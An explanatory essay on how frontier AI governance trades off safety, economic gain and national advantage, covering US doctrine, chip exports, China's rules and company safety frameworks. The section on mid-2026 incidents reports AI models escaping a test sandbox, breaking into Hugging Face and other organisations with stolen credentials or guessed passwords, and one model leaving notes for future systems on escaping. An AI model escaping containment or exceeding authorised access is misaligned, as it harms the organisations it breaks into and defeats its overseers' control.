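# How Safety, Economic Benefit and National Interest Are Weighed in Frontier AI Governance

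## What is being traded off, and who decides

Frontier AI governance is the mix of laws, international agreements, company policies and informal pressure that determines how developers build and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. Each new generation of models displaces an older one from this class, and lawmakers who write rules for frontier models have to decide how to identify them. Few developers work at this level. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts around five American companies, led by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, alongside their competitors in China.

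Decisions about these systems serve three aims. Safety means avoiding serious harm caused by AI accidents, misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. Economic benefit covers gains in output, income, health and company revenue from developing and using AI. National interest is a state's security, power, independence and prosperity relative to other states. If two rival states gain equally from a new medical model, both are better off, but neither has moved ahead of the other.

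Often the aims agree. A model that leaks its customers' secrets is bad for all three. But each pair can also come apart.

Safety and revenue conflicted over Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had ready by spring 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* relays reports that Mythos could, on its own, find and exploit thousands of previously unknown software flaws in systems that banks and water companies rely on. Anthropic restricted access to the model, and so passed up sales of a product it had already paid to develop.

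Safety and national interest conflict when one country's developers slow down and a rival's do not. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead. But the United States would lose that much only if all its leading developers paused together. A developer that pauses alone mostly loses ground to its American competitors.

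Selling advanced chips to China sets economic benefit against national interest. When the American chip designer Nvidia sells to Chinese buyers, it earns revenue, but a rival state gains computing power. The Biden administration restricted this trade in 2022. In *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, the political scientist Michael McFaul puts the cost of a full economic break with China at more than $1 trillion in American sales over a decade. He favours blocking only the technology that threatens US security.

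### Three ways to settle a conflict

One method is to convert each aim into a common unit, usually money, and pick the option with the highest expected total. Suppose a delay costs C in forgone benefits and reduces the probability of a catastrophe by Δp, and the catastrophe would cost L. The delay is worthwhile if Δp × L is greater than C. With invented figures of $10 billion for C and $10 trillion for L, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the probability by more than 0.1 percentage points. The calculation is easy, but the inputs are hard to obtain because nobody can measure so small a change in the probability of something that has never happened, and a lead over a rival state has no agreed dollar value.

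A decision-maker can avoid weighing risks against benefits by setting a limit that no gain may override. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control". By its logic, no forecast of medical progress would justify an exemption. Amodei proposes a conditional limit, which would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. With either approach, the dispute becomes where to set the limit and who measures whether a model exceeds it. A badly placed limit can forbid useful systems or allow dangerous ones, and whoever set it has ruled out weighing those consequences.

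The parties can also look for a measure that serves both aims. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* (2026) describes one emerging norm of this sort, in which developers evaluate a powerful model for a period and then release it in stages, first to trusted institutions. The developer begins to earn revenue while society adapts gradually. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues more broadly that responsible practices attract recruits, customers and favourable coverage, so rivals copy them, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Nvidia also has an interest in its argument that its sales to China keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Almost anyone who wants a policy has a reason to claim that it involves no trade-off, so such claims need checking case by case.

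They are sometimes true, though, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a company has four ways to handle a new model, each with an invented score from 0 to 10 for safety and another for revenue.

| Option | Safety | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 2 | 9 |
| Test, then release in stages | 6 | 7 |
| Hold back for a year | 8 | 2 |
| Release, withdraw in haste, release again | 3 | 4 |

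When the company chooses among immediate release, staged release and a year's wait, it can gain revenue only by giving up some safety, and vice versa. The hasty withdrawal is worse than staged release on both. Economists call such an option inefficient, meaning that another option is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A company that has chosen the withdrawal by mistake may believe that it can raise revenue only at the expense of safety, when it could have more of both.

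A case close to the one in the bottom row occurred in June 2026. After Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, the US government put it under export controls that barred non-Americans from using it. Anthropic decided that it could comply only by blocking everyone. On 30 June, after the company had adjusted the safeguards, the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Agreeing on the adjustment before the release would have provided the same protection without the weeks of lost use. It is unclear whether the two sides could have done so, because the government had no settled procedure for it. Mint suggests that officials probably just used the only power they had.

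### Who controls what

Companies decide what to train, when to release it, to whom and with what safeguards. Chatham House, a British policy institute, judges that private companies make the most consequential decisions on AI development everywhere outside China's state-directed laboratories, in "opaque and largely unregulated environments". Chip makers such as Nvidia and TSMC and cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft also hold power, because developers depend on them for computing. In a January 2026 essay excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked his own industry, AI companies, as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, models and expertise and have daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users.

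Governments make law, control exports, fund research and can force a product off the market, as the Fable episode demonstrated. But regulators mostly lack the computing power and technical staff to examine a frontier model themselves, so they rely on what developers report or on access that developers volunteer. Public spending on AI is also far below private investment. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares roughly $3.3 billion of US government spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The figures cover different years and different kinds of spending, but adjusting for those differences would not close the gap.

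International bodies can convene states, commission scientific advice and draft common texts. The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, but it cannot override an unwilling member. Chatham House warns that because the UN works by consensus, the least willing states tend to determine what is agreed.

Investors decide whether a developer can pay for its next model, and in a listed company they normally elect the directors. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It had repeatedly warned investors beforehand that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announced delay. This is weak evidence that shareholders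 welcome caution, because Common Dreams dates Amodei's essay to the Monday night, and the shares may have risen before it appeared.

Voters influence how much risk a country accepts by electing the people who write its laws. This influence is slow, and AI competes with every other issue on the ballot. Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian translation of a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, points out that the danger from AI remains abstract to most people, which makes it hard for politicians to build lasting support for oversight.

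Writers disagree over which of these actors matters most. In a state-centred account, governments decide how to trade off the aims, under pressure from their rivalry with one another. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, "Winning the AI Race", is an official example. *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, disputes the plan and describes it as treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. In a firm-centred account, AI companies make these decisions, under pressure from competition with one another. The *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear analogy leans towards this account. It contrasts nuclear weapons, which states built and still control, with AI, which private companies build under strong commercial incentives and faster than states can regulate.

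The same event can fit either account. The Atlantic Council says the creators of the Mythos model chose to restrict it. Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the government as in charge. In the Council's June 2026 podcast interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”*, he says that officials became alarmed in April, seized control of the model, allowed its release and then ordered Anthropic to withdraw it. Both are probably partly right. Officials could stop a release, but they depended on the company to build the safeguards that made them willing to lift the ban.

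Who decides is also a separate question from who should decide. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's warning that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and sees it as a reason not to let a chief executive whose company is winning that competition set the pace of development. Mallaby reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He says progress would continue even if Google closed its AI work tomorrow, so only governments can slow every developer at once, and probably only the American and Chinese governments acting together.

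### The AI trilemma

Mallaby and his colleague Sebastian Elbaum gave this conflict its best-known label in "The AI Trilemma", an essay the Council on Foreign Relations lists as published in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 February 2026. As Mallaby restates it in the interview, American policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and these goals conflict "in certain respects". He thinks Washington's piecemeal measures cannot reconcile them, and proposes a federal authority empowered to test every frontier model before release.

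A strict trilemma allows any two of three things but never all three. Mallaby makes a weaker claim, and his goals only partly match safety, economic benefit and national interest. Public anxiety, in particular, is a poor proxy for safety. People worry about their jobs as well as about catastrophe, and a government can calm them without making any model safer, or reduce a danger they had never heard of. Mallaby's interviewer, Dan Kurtz-Phelan, groups advantage over China with economic growth and treats protection against a national-security catastrophe as a separate goal.

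Mallaby worries more about criminals and terrorists obtaining a model like Mythos than about a narrower American lead, because he expects Chinese developers to reach that level within about a year and release the result for anyone to run. He would therefore loosen the chip controls a little in exchange for a joint arrangement with China. A policymaker who considers only the lead over China would see that exchange as a pure loss.

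Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, uses the same word for a different set of goals: democratic accountability, public control of strategic infrastructure, and technological competitiveness. In his view, Washington has tied itself to a few companies that answer to shareholders, Beijing has abolished the line between public and private, and Europe has written ambitious rules for technology it does not control. His version replaces safety with the question of who decides.

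### From Bletchley to December 2026

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and other states signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. President Biden had just issued an executive order on AI that imposed few binding constraints on developers. The European Union completed its AI Act in 2024, after France and Germany had successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements for general-purpose models. Summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi as the emphasis moved from safety to competitiveness. The shift was sharpest in Washington, where the new Trump administration set out to shield the industry from regulation.

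Mythos interrupted that course. Amodei, whose company built the model, wrote in June 2026 that it proved AI systems to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence", and the administration acted as if it agreed. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking some companies to let the government review powerful models 30 days before release. The restrictions on Fable came two weeks later, not long after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

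AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, then entered outside systems without authorisation in a series of incidents. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models with many of their usual safeguards switched off. The models escaped their closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, then used stolen credentials and another unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of them reportedly left notes on how later AI systems could get out more easily, according to Business Standard's *The canary in the AI coal mine*, an opinion column from August 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures that followed from other companies. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations.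 Meta admitted a similar breach on 5 August and blamed a misconfigured test. On 18 September, after a newspaper's inquiry, Google acknowledged that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords. On 28 September the research group Transluce reported attempts on a Canadian government website that it could not confidently attribute to OpenAI. Business Standard notes that in the Hugging Face case the developer had weakened the safeguards on purpose and no serious harm followed. Even so, the incidents showed that several leading developers had failed to contain their own models during tests, so such failures were no longer hypothetical.

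The industry's tone changed within weeks. In mid-September Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because its researchers raised safety concerns. The White House reached a voluntary accord with the companies and agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents.

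Development itself did not slow at the same rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The company also released new versions of Fable and Mythos that month. At the start of December, pretraining of its next model was on hold until January, and Amodei had said he would extend the delay if safety progress fell short. Democrats were also due to take control of Congress in January.

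## Governments that put national advantage first

When the three aims conflict, some governments first consider how a decision would affect their country's position against its rivals. They give safety some weight, but they see a rival's lead as a danger in itself, often the greatest one, and expect a safety measure to justify any loss of their own lead. The Trump administration has based federal policy on this view. China's leaders say they aim to balance development and security, and in some respects they regulate companies more strictly than Washington does.

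### The case for staying ahead

The argument for putting national advantage first starts from insecurity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how very capable AI could upset relations between states, describes an international system with no central authority, in which no state can count on others for help and each looks to its own strength. AI matters in such a system because automated labour could become the main source of economic competitiveness, and because a state with much better military AI could dominate its rivals. Even a government with no wish to dominate anyone therefore has a reason to stop a rival from gaining that advantage first. The paper warns, however, that bids for dominance could destabilise relations between states.

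A leading state also expects to shape global standards. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set those standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. If a foreign hospital or ministry builds its services on American chips, cloud computing and models, it also adopts their technical standards, and switching later is expensive. In *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Vivek Chilukuri cites the precedent of Huawei, which often beat Western competitors for 4G and 5G networks because it offered financing, equipment and support in one package.

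*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that states that hold back on AI "fall irreversibly behind" because AI has no substitute. It contrasts AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which states could give up or limit because conventional weapons served most of the same military purposes. It adds that economic competition would drive AI development even under a military truce. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that falling behind is irreversible. Latecomers can sometimes catch up even in an indispensable technology, and Chinese developers have so far stayed within months of American ones. Irreversibility would be more plausible if AI sped up AI research so much that a short lead kept growing.

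Holders of this view also defend it on safety grounds. Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports President Trump's claim that winning would itself help to address the risks. According to the action plan, American models are ahead, so the dangers they present are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon possess. The leading country can therefore find a new hacking capability first and repair its defences before others have it. This works only if the country uses that time to strengthen its defences and keeps the model from being stolen, because otherwise its lead just makes the danger arrive sooner.

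The earlier rule for delays, Δp × L > C, set the reduced risk of catastrophe against the forgone benefits. A small addition shows where supporters and critics part. Let Δq be the increase in the probability that a rival takes the lead, and V the loss if it does. The delay is then worthwhile only if

Δp × L > C + Δq × V.

In this example, C is still $10 billion and L is still $10 trillion, and V is also $10 trillion. All three figures are invented. If the delay raises the rival's chances by five percentage points, it must cut the probability of catastrophe by 5.1 points to be worthwhile. If it raises them by 0.1 points, a cut of 0.2 points is enough. So a person can fear a Chinese lead as much as a catastrophe and still favour a delay, if the delay barely affects who leads. The two probabilities are also linked, because the delay prevents less harm, and Δp is smaller, if the rival would build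 the same dangerous system regardless.

### Military–economic adaptationism

This reasoning rests on a theory about why societies adopt powerful technology whether or not they like it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, explained it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Historians who study individual decisions tend to find people making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems able to resist. Dafoe thinks both can be right, because competition operates above the level of individual decisions.

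Military–economic adaptationism is an account of how competition spreads technology. Many groups can ignore a new technology at first, but once one group uses it to gain a military or economic advantage, the others come under pressure and either adopt it or lose resources to those that have. After enough rounds, most surviving societies have adopted the technology, even if few of them wanted the change.

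The process does not require constant war, because leaders can foresee defeat and reform in advance, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel before flying it. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection. It helps explain why claims that a country is losing ground to an adversary carry such force in its domestic politics, even in peacetime.

Dafoe's main historical case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, which could choose its own way of life only until a stronger power decided to interfere. The regime gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and, by his account, paid them not to make guns until the skill was lost. Japan kept to this course for roughly 200 years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to return with more ships. After about 15 years of upheaval, Japan's new government set out to learn everything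 it could from Western industry.

The same case shows that the theory constrains governments only loosely in the short run. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, observes that Japan was an island and hard to invade, so it had more freedom to refuse than a state on the Asian steppe would have had. Dafoe himself says that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era. Since the theory is consistent with two centuries of refusal, it cannot by itself show that a six-month delay would be ruinous. AI may shorten the time a government can safely hold out, but the general theory cannot establish this without evidence about AI and about rivals.

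*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Dafoe co-wrote, applies the idea directly to AI. It suggests that national competition might override regulation and deliberate slowdowns, because rivalry favours technologies that make a group more competitive, whatever their effect on human welfare. But it also says that a large accident or a credible near miss could change public opinion, legal liability and regulation so much that developers could no longer take the next step, even if it remained technically possible.

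Their remark about welfare matters for anyone who turns the theory into advice. The theory predicts which societies last, and adopters could win without creating a world worth having. Dafoe's original scheme also placed an environmental test above military and economic competition. A society could outcompete its neighbours and still fail because its way of life destroyed the environment it depended on. A state that wins a race to build AI it cannot control might fail in a similar way. Selection therefore gives governments a reason to adopt AI, but not to ignore safety.

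### Federal doctrine in the United States

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025) three days after returning to office. It commits the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" for the sake of prosperity, security and human flourishing. Trump had already revoked Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI. The new order required officials to review all agency actions taken under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of dominance. Agencies were to grant every available exemption until those changes were made. In practice, a Biden-era safeguard now had to be compatible with American leadership to survive. A December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), again tied leadership in AI to national and economic security and to "dominance across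 many domains".

The first order also called for a plan within 180 days. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation in which Trump calls unchallenged technological dominance "a national security imperative". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. To speed up innovation, it directs agencies to remove federal rules that hinder AI, to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary AI-related funds, and to review Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden. It also directs the Commerce Department to assemble packages of American chips, models, software and standards for allies to buy.

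The plan still includes safety work, but mostly where it protects national security or keeps AI usable. Federal experts are to work with developers to test whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Agencies are to prepare for AI failures that disrupt critical services. Janet Egan, one of the CNAS commentators, argues that this preparation serves the plan's own goal, because the United States could lose its lead after a large AI incident, much as a couple of major accidents set nuclear energy back by decades. Her colleague Morgan Peirce thinks the measures are too weak for a serious cyber emergency because they rely on sharing information rather than on government and industry planning and training together beforehand.

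The United States wants allies to depend on American technology, but Chilukuri reports that foreign governments already worry about their dependence on American cloud companies. Seeking dominance more openly gives allies more reason to pay for alternatives.

Trump held to this doctrine in September 2026, when leading developers themselves asked for a slower pace and he refused. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that a hurried attempt by Congress to regulate AI would lose the race to China.

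Yet neither man rejected every limit. Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation without describing any, and Johnson wanted "some guardrails". Trump also claimed that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. The Associated Press article *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he cited his administration's success in stopping Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. He rejected a standing rule that would limit development in advance and preferred officials to step in case by case. This approach lets a president act quickly but leaves companies guessing what will provoke him, as the temporary ban on Fable had shown. Later that month the White House settled for a voluntary accord.

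David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, took a different position. He told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. He added that caution was in their own interest, because a damaging cyberattack by their products could expose them to huge legal claims. His doctrine is state-centred but leaves the crucial decision of whether to slow down to firms. It also does not address part of the developers' request. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination, which no company can arrange by slowing down on its own.

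The administration's suspicions about the developers' motives conflict. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the warnings a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Sacks suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect them from newer competitors. A rule that would bankrupt the leading companies is unlikely to protect them as well. Neither suspicion shows whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a rule that is also needed.

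### From "safety" to "security"

Two government institutes changed their names as these priorities took hold. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute around the time of the 2023 Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, days after US Vice President JD Vance attacked onerous AI regulation at the Paris summit. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Much of CAISI's work concerns security, although the word is not in its name.

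Testing continued after the change of name. The action plan assigns CAISI to evaluate American frontier models for national security risks and to check Chinese models for backdoors, censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. The checks on Chinese models serve the rivalry between the two countries as much as accident prevention. *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, finds the plan's security concerns broad enough to affect the whole AI industry, not just defence contractors. Officials who distrust "AI safety" as a pretext for regulation may accept the same test when its purpose is to protect the country from attack.

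But the new language of security fits some dangers better than others. A security agency usually looks for an adversary, such as a spy, a terrorist or a hostile state. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no adversary had sent them. If officials treat security as protection from enemies, they may neglect failures of this kind, or notice them only once an enemy could exploit them. Still, an institute with limited staff can study the gravest harms more thoroughly if it does not also have to judge political bias.

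### Selling chips to a rival

Chip exports to China complicate the doctrine of putting national advantage first, because they can set economic aims against military ones. *The Tragedy of Productivity* claims that AI progress serves both aims "identically", so a nation cannot put one before the other. That may hold for a country developing AI at home, but not for one exporting the chips needed to develop it. The US government has changed its policy on these exports more than once.

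The Biden administration's controls of October 2022 stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence, and a revision a year later extended them to the weaker versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less processing power but fast enough memory to run trained models well. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed worldwide limits on access to AI chips, which angered allies. Trump rescinded the plan and promoted American technology abroad instead. Yet his administration also required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, which stopped its sale to China.

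The government reversed course within months. Nvidia announced on 14 July 2025 that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Trump confirmed that the company would give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. On 8 December he said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's peak processing speed, to approved Chinese customers for a 25 per cent share. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remained barred. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Exporters had to show that American customers would not face shortages, submit the chips to independent testing in the United States, and keep shipments to China below half the volume sold in the United States. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government chose to collect its share as an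 import tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing.

Permission to sell chips to China brought Nvidia few sales at first. Chinese regulators summoned the company at the end of July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales for the quarter ending in October. In late February 2026, it told investors that the US government had approved small quantities of the H200 for China, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether the Chinese government would let the chips in.

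Supporters of sales argue that an American company will use the revenue to develop better chips, while a ban would send its customers to Chinese manufacturers. CNAS's Ruby Scanlon similarly argues that if foreign competitors can still sell comparable chipmaking equipment, a unilateral ban costs American firms the income that pays for their research. Supporters also cite Nvidia's claim that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This can be consistent with strict controls on chipmaking tools, because a country that cannot make good chips has to keep buying them. But Beijing's reluctance to depend on American chips weakens the argument, because a government that fears dependence will support its own manufacturers whether or not Nvidia may sell, and can use American chips to fill the gap until those manufacturers catch up.

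The administration's own plan, published nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, makes the case for controls. It argues that computing power enables "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", so denying it to adversaries is a matter of national security. It recommends closer enforcement, location checks on chips and new controls on components of chipmaking machines. A revenue share does not address this security concern. If Nvidia sells $1 billion of H200s, the Treasury receives $250 million and China receives as much computing power as it would have without the fee. The payment makes sense only if the sale was already acceptable on security grounds, or if officials are willing to accept money in exchange for a smaller lead. Geoff Gertz of CNAS also notes that, after the H20 reversal, allies whom Washington was asking to restrict their own exports no longer knew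 what US strategy was.

Critics of export controls doubt that they work. Chips can be smuggled, and Caleb Withers of CNAS judges that smuggling is growing. He also observed in July 2025, almost three years after the first controls, that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were beating American open-weight models in capability and use. The controls had not kept Chinese developers from producing models that the rest of the world wanted. But the comparison leaves out the closed models that American companies sell, and China might have advanced faster without the controls.

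*The LLM Mirage* (2026) disputes the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. It predicts wars of attrition, won by the side that can make each exchange of losses cost its enemy more. A small specialised model that helps a cheap drone find its target, or lets a swarm attack together, could threaten an aircraft carrier without any advanced general-purpose AI, and controls based on computing power would not cover it. This is a good reason not to treat chip controls as a complete defence policy, but a weaker reason to abandon them, because training and running frontier models still takes a great many chips, and the cyber capabilities that alarmed Washington in 2026 came from such models.

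### China's balance of development and security

China's official texts describe a balance between development and security rather than ranking one above the other. The State Council's 2017 AI plan aims to make the country the world's major centre of AI innovation by 2030, so national advantage is an explicit goal. The rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI brought unprecedented opportunities and risks, and that it must be safe, reliable and controllable. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", so a promise to put *anquan* first may refer to preventing accidents, repelling foreign threats or protecting Party rule.

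China's 2023 rules for AI services offered to the public are stricter than any US federal rules. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. It must also uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that might undermine state power. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. US federal officials, by contrast, ask developers to submit powerful models for review voluntarily.

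China does not necessarily restrain frontier development more tightly overall. The 2023 rules exempt research and systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them. The rules also focus heavily on political control of what a model writes, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square may still help someone attack a power grid.

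Chinese experts have begun to address that wider range of dangers. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, a body based in Beijing. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, as well as foreign universities. The report ranks misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It describes catastrophic risks as less well understood, but where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it calls for tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. Across 24 countries, it found institutions better developed than technical testing, verification and accountability. The report does not represent any government's position, so it is evidence of what Chinese companies and researchers will discuss in public, not of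 what Beijing will require. It also leaves out military AI, where a government would find it hardest to give up an advantage for safety.

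## Letting AI companies set their own safety limits

When David Sacks told developers to slow down if their own models scared them, he left a decision about public safety to private companies. Some developers had taken on that role years earlier. They publish their own safety limits and judge whether they have kept to them. Little enforces these limits beyond the companies' reputations and outside scrutiny. Supporters of this approach argue that companies are best placed to weigh safety against profit, at least until governments can write good rules. Critics reply that companies also gain the most from deciding in favour of profit.

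### Why companies might decide well

Companies usually see new dangers first because they test a model long before the public can use it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied Anthropic's internal work in autumn 2026 and learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. A regulator who examined only released products would not have known about them.

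Companies can also act faster than legislatures, and they can correct a bad rule of their own within weeks. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, observes that Congress can take several years to pass a law, while AI models took four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He also thinks a law written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take or how to test for them.

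Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, proposes a method for working at this speed. Research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so he wants companies to publish rough commitments early and improve them in use, as they do with their products. He asks critics to tolerate thin justifications and to check how often a company revises its commitments and whether it eventually answers the questions it has listed as open. Karnofsky went on to lead Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its own commitments, so he has a stake in the method. The method also depends on early mistakes being small, and the theft of a model would not be, because the company could not recall it the way it can withdraw a faulty feature.

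A careful company may also have more influence if it is at the front. It can study the most capable models, and its rivals have to compete with it for staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei on encouraging a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy responsible practices, by asking recruits who chose Anthropic for such a practice to say so to the companies they turned down. There is some public evidence of such copying. Amodei's September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed three stages: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among developers in democracies, and eventually some coordination with China and others. Anthropic committed to the first stage, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI soon did the same.

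But a company has to keep building more capable models to stay at the front, and thezvi objects that this pushes its rivals to do the same. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. The evaluator pledge shows that a leading company can influence another, but Anthropic and OpenAI were close competitors when they made it, so it does not show that Anthropic needed to be ahead.

### How a safety framework works

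A safety framework is a company's published policy linking what its models can do to the safeguards they must have. The company first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, and then tests its models for that ability. If a model has it, the company must add certain safeguards, and someone has to decide whether they are good enough to proceed.

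One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions only for trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the filters and guards the model's weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run it. Company experts draft an assessment of the remaining risk. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission.

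OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. According to The Decoder, a model with High capability needs safeguards before release, while one with Critical capability also needs them during development. Safeguards during development matter because a model can do damage before release, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. An internal safety group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision. In both companies, therefore, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough are also responsible for its commercial success.

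Thresholds are hardest to define for general dangers. Anthropic has one for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, which a model could cross by doubling the pace of progress. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) rather than 18. AI must also plausibly be responsible for much of the speed-up. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required more subjective judgement than it would like.

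### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's framework once contained an unconditional limit, which in principle no amount of lost revenue could override. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) repeated the company's 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

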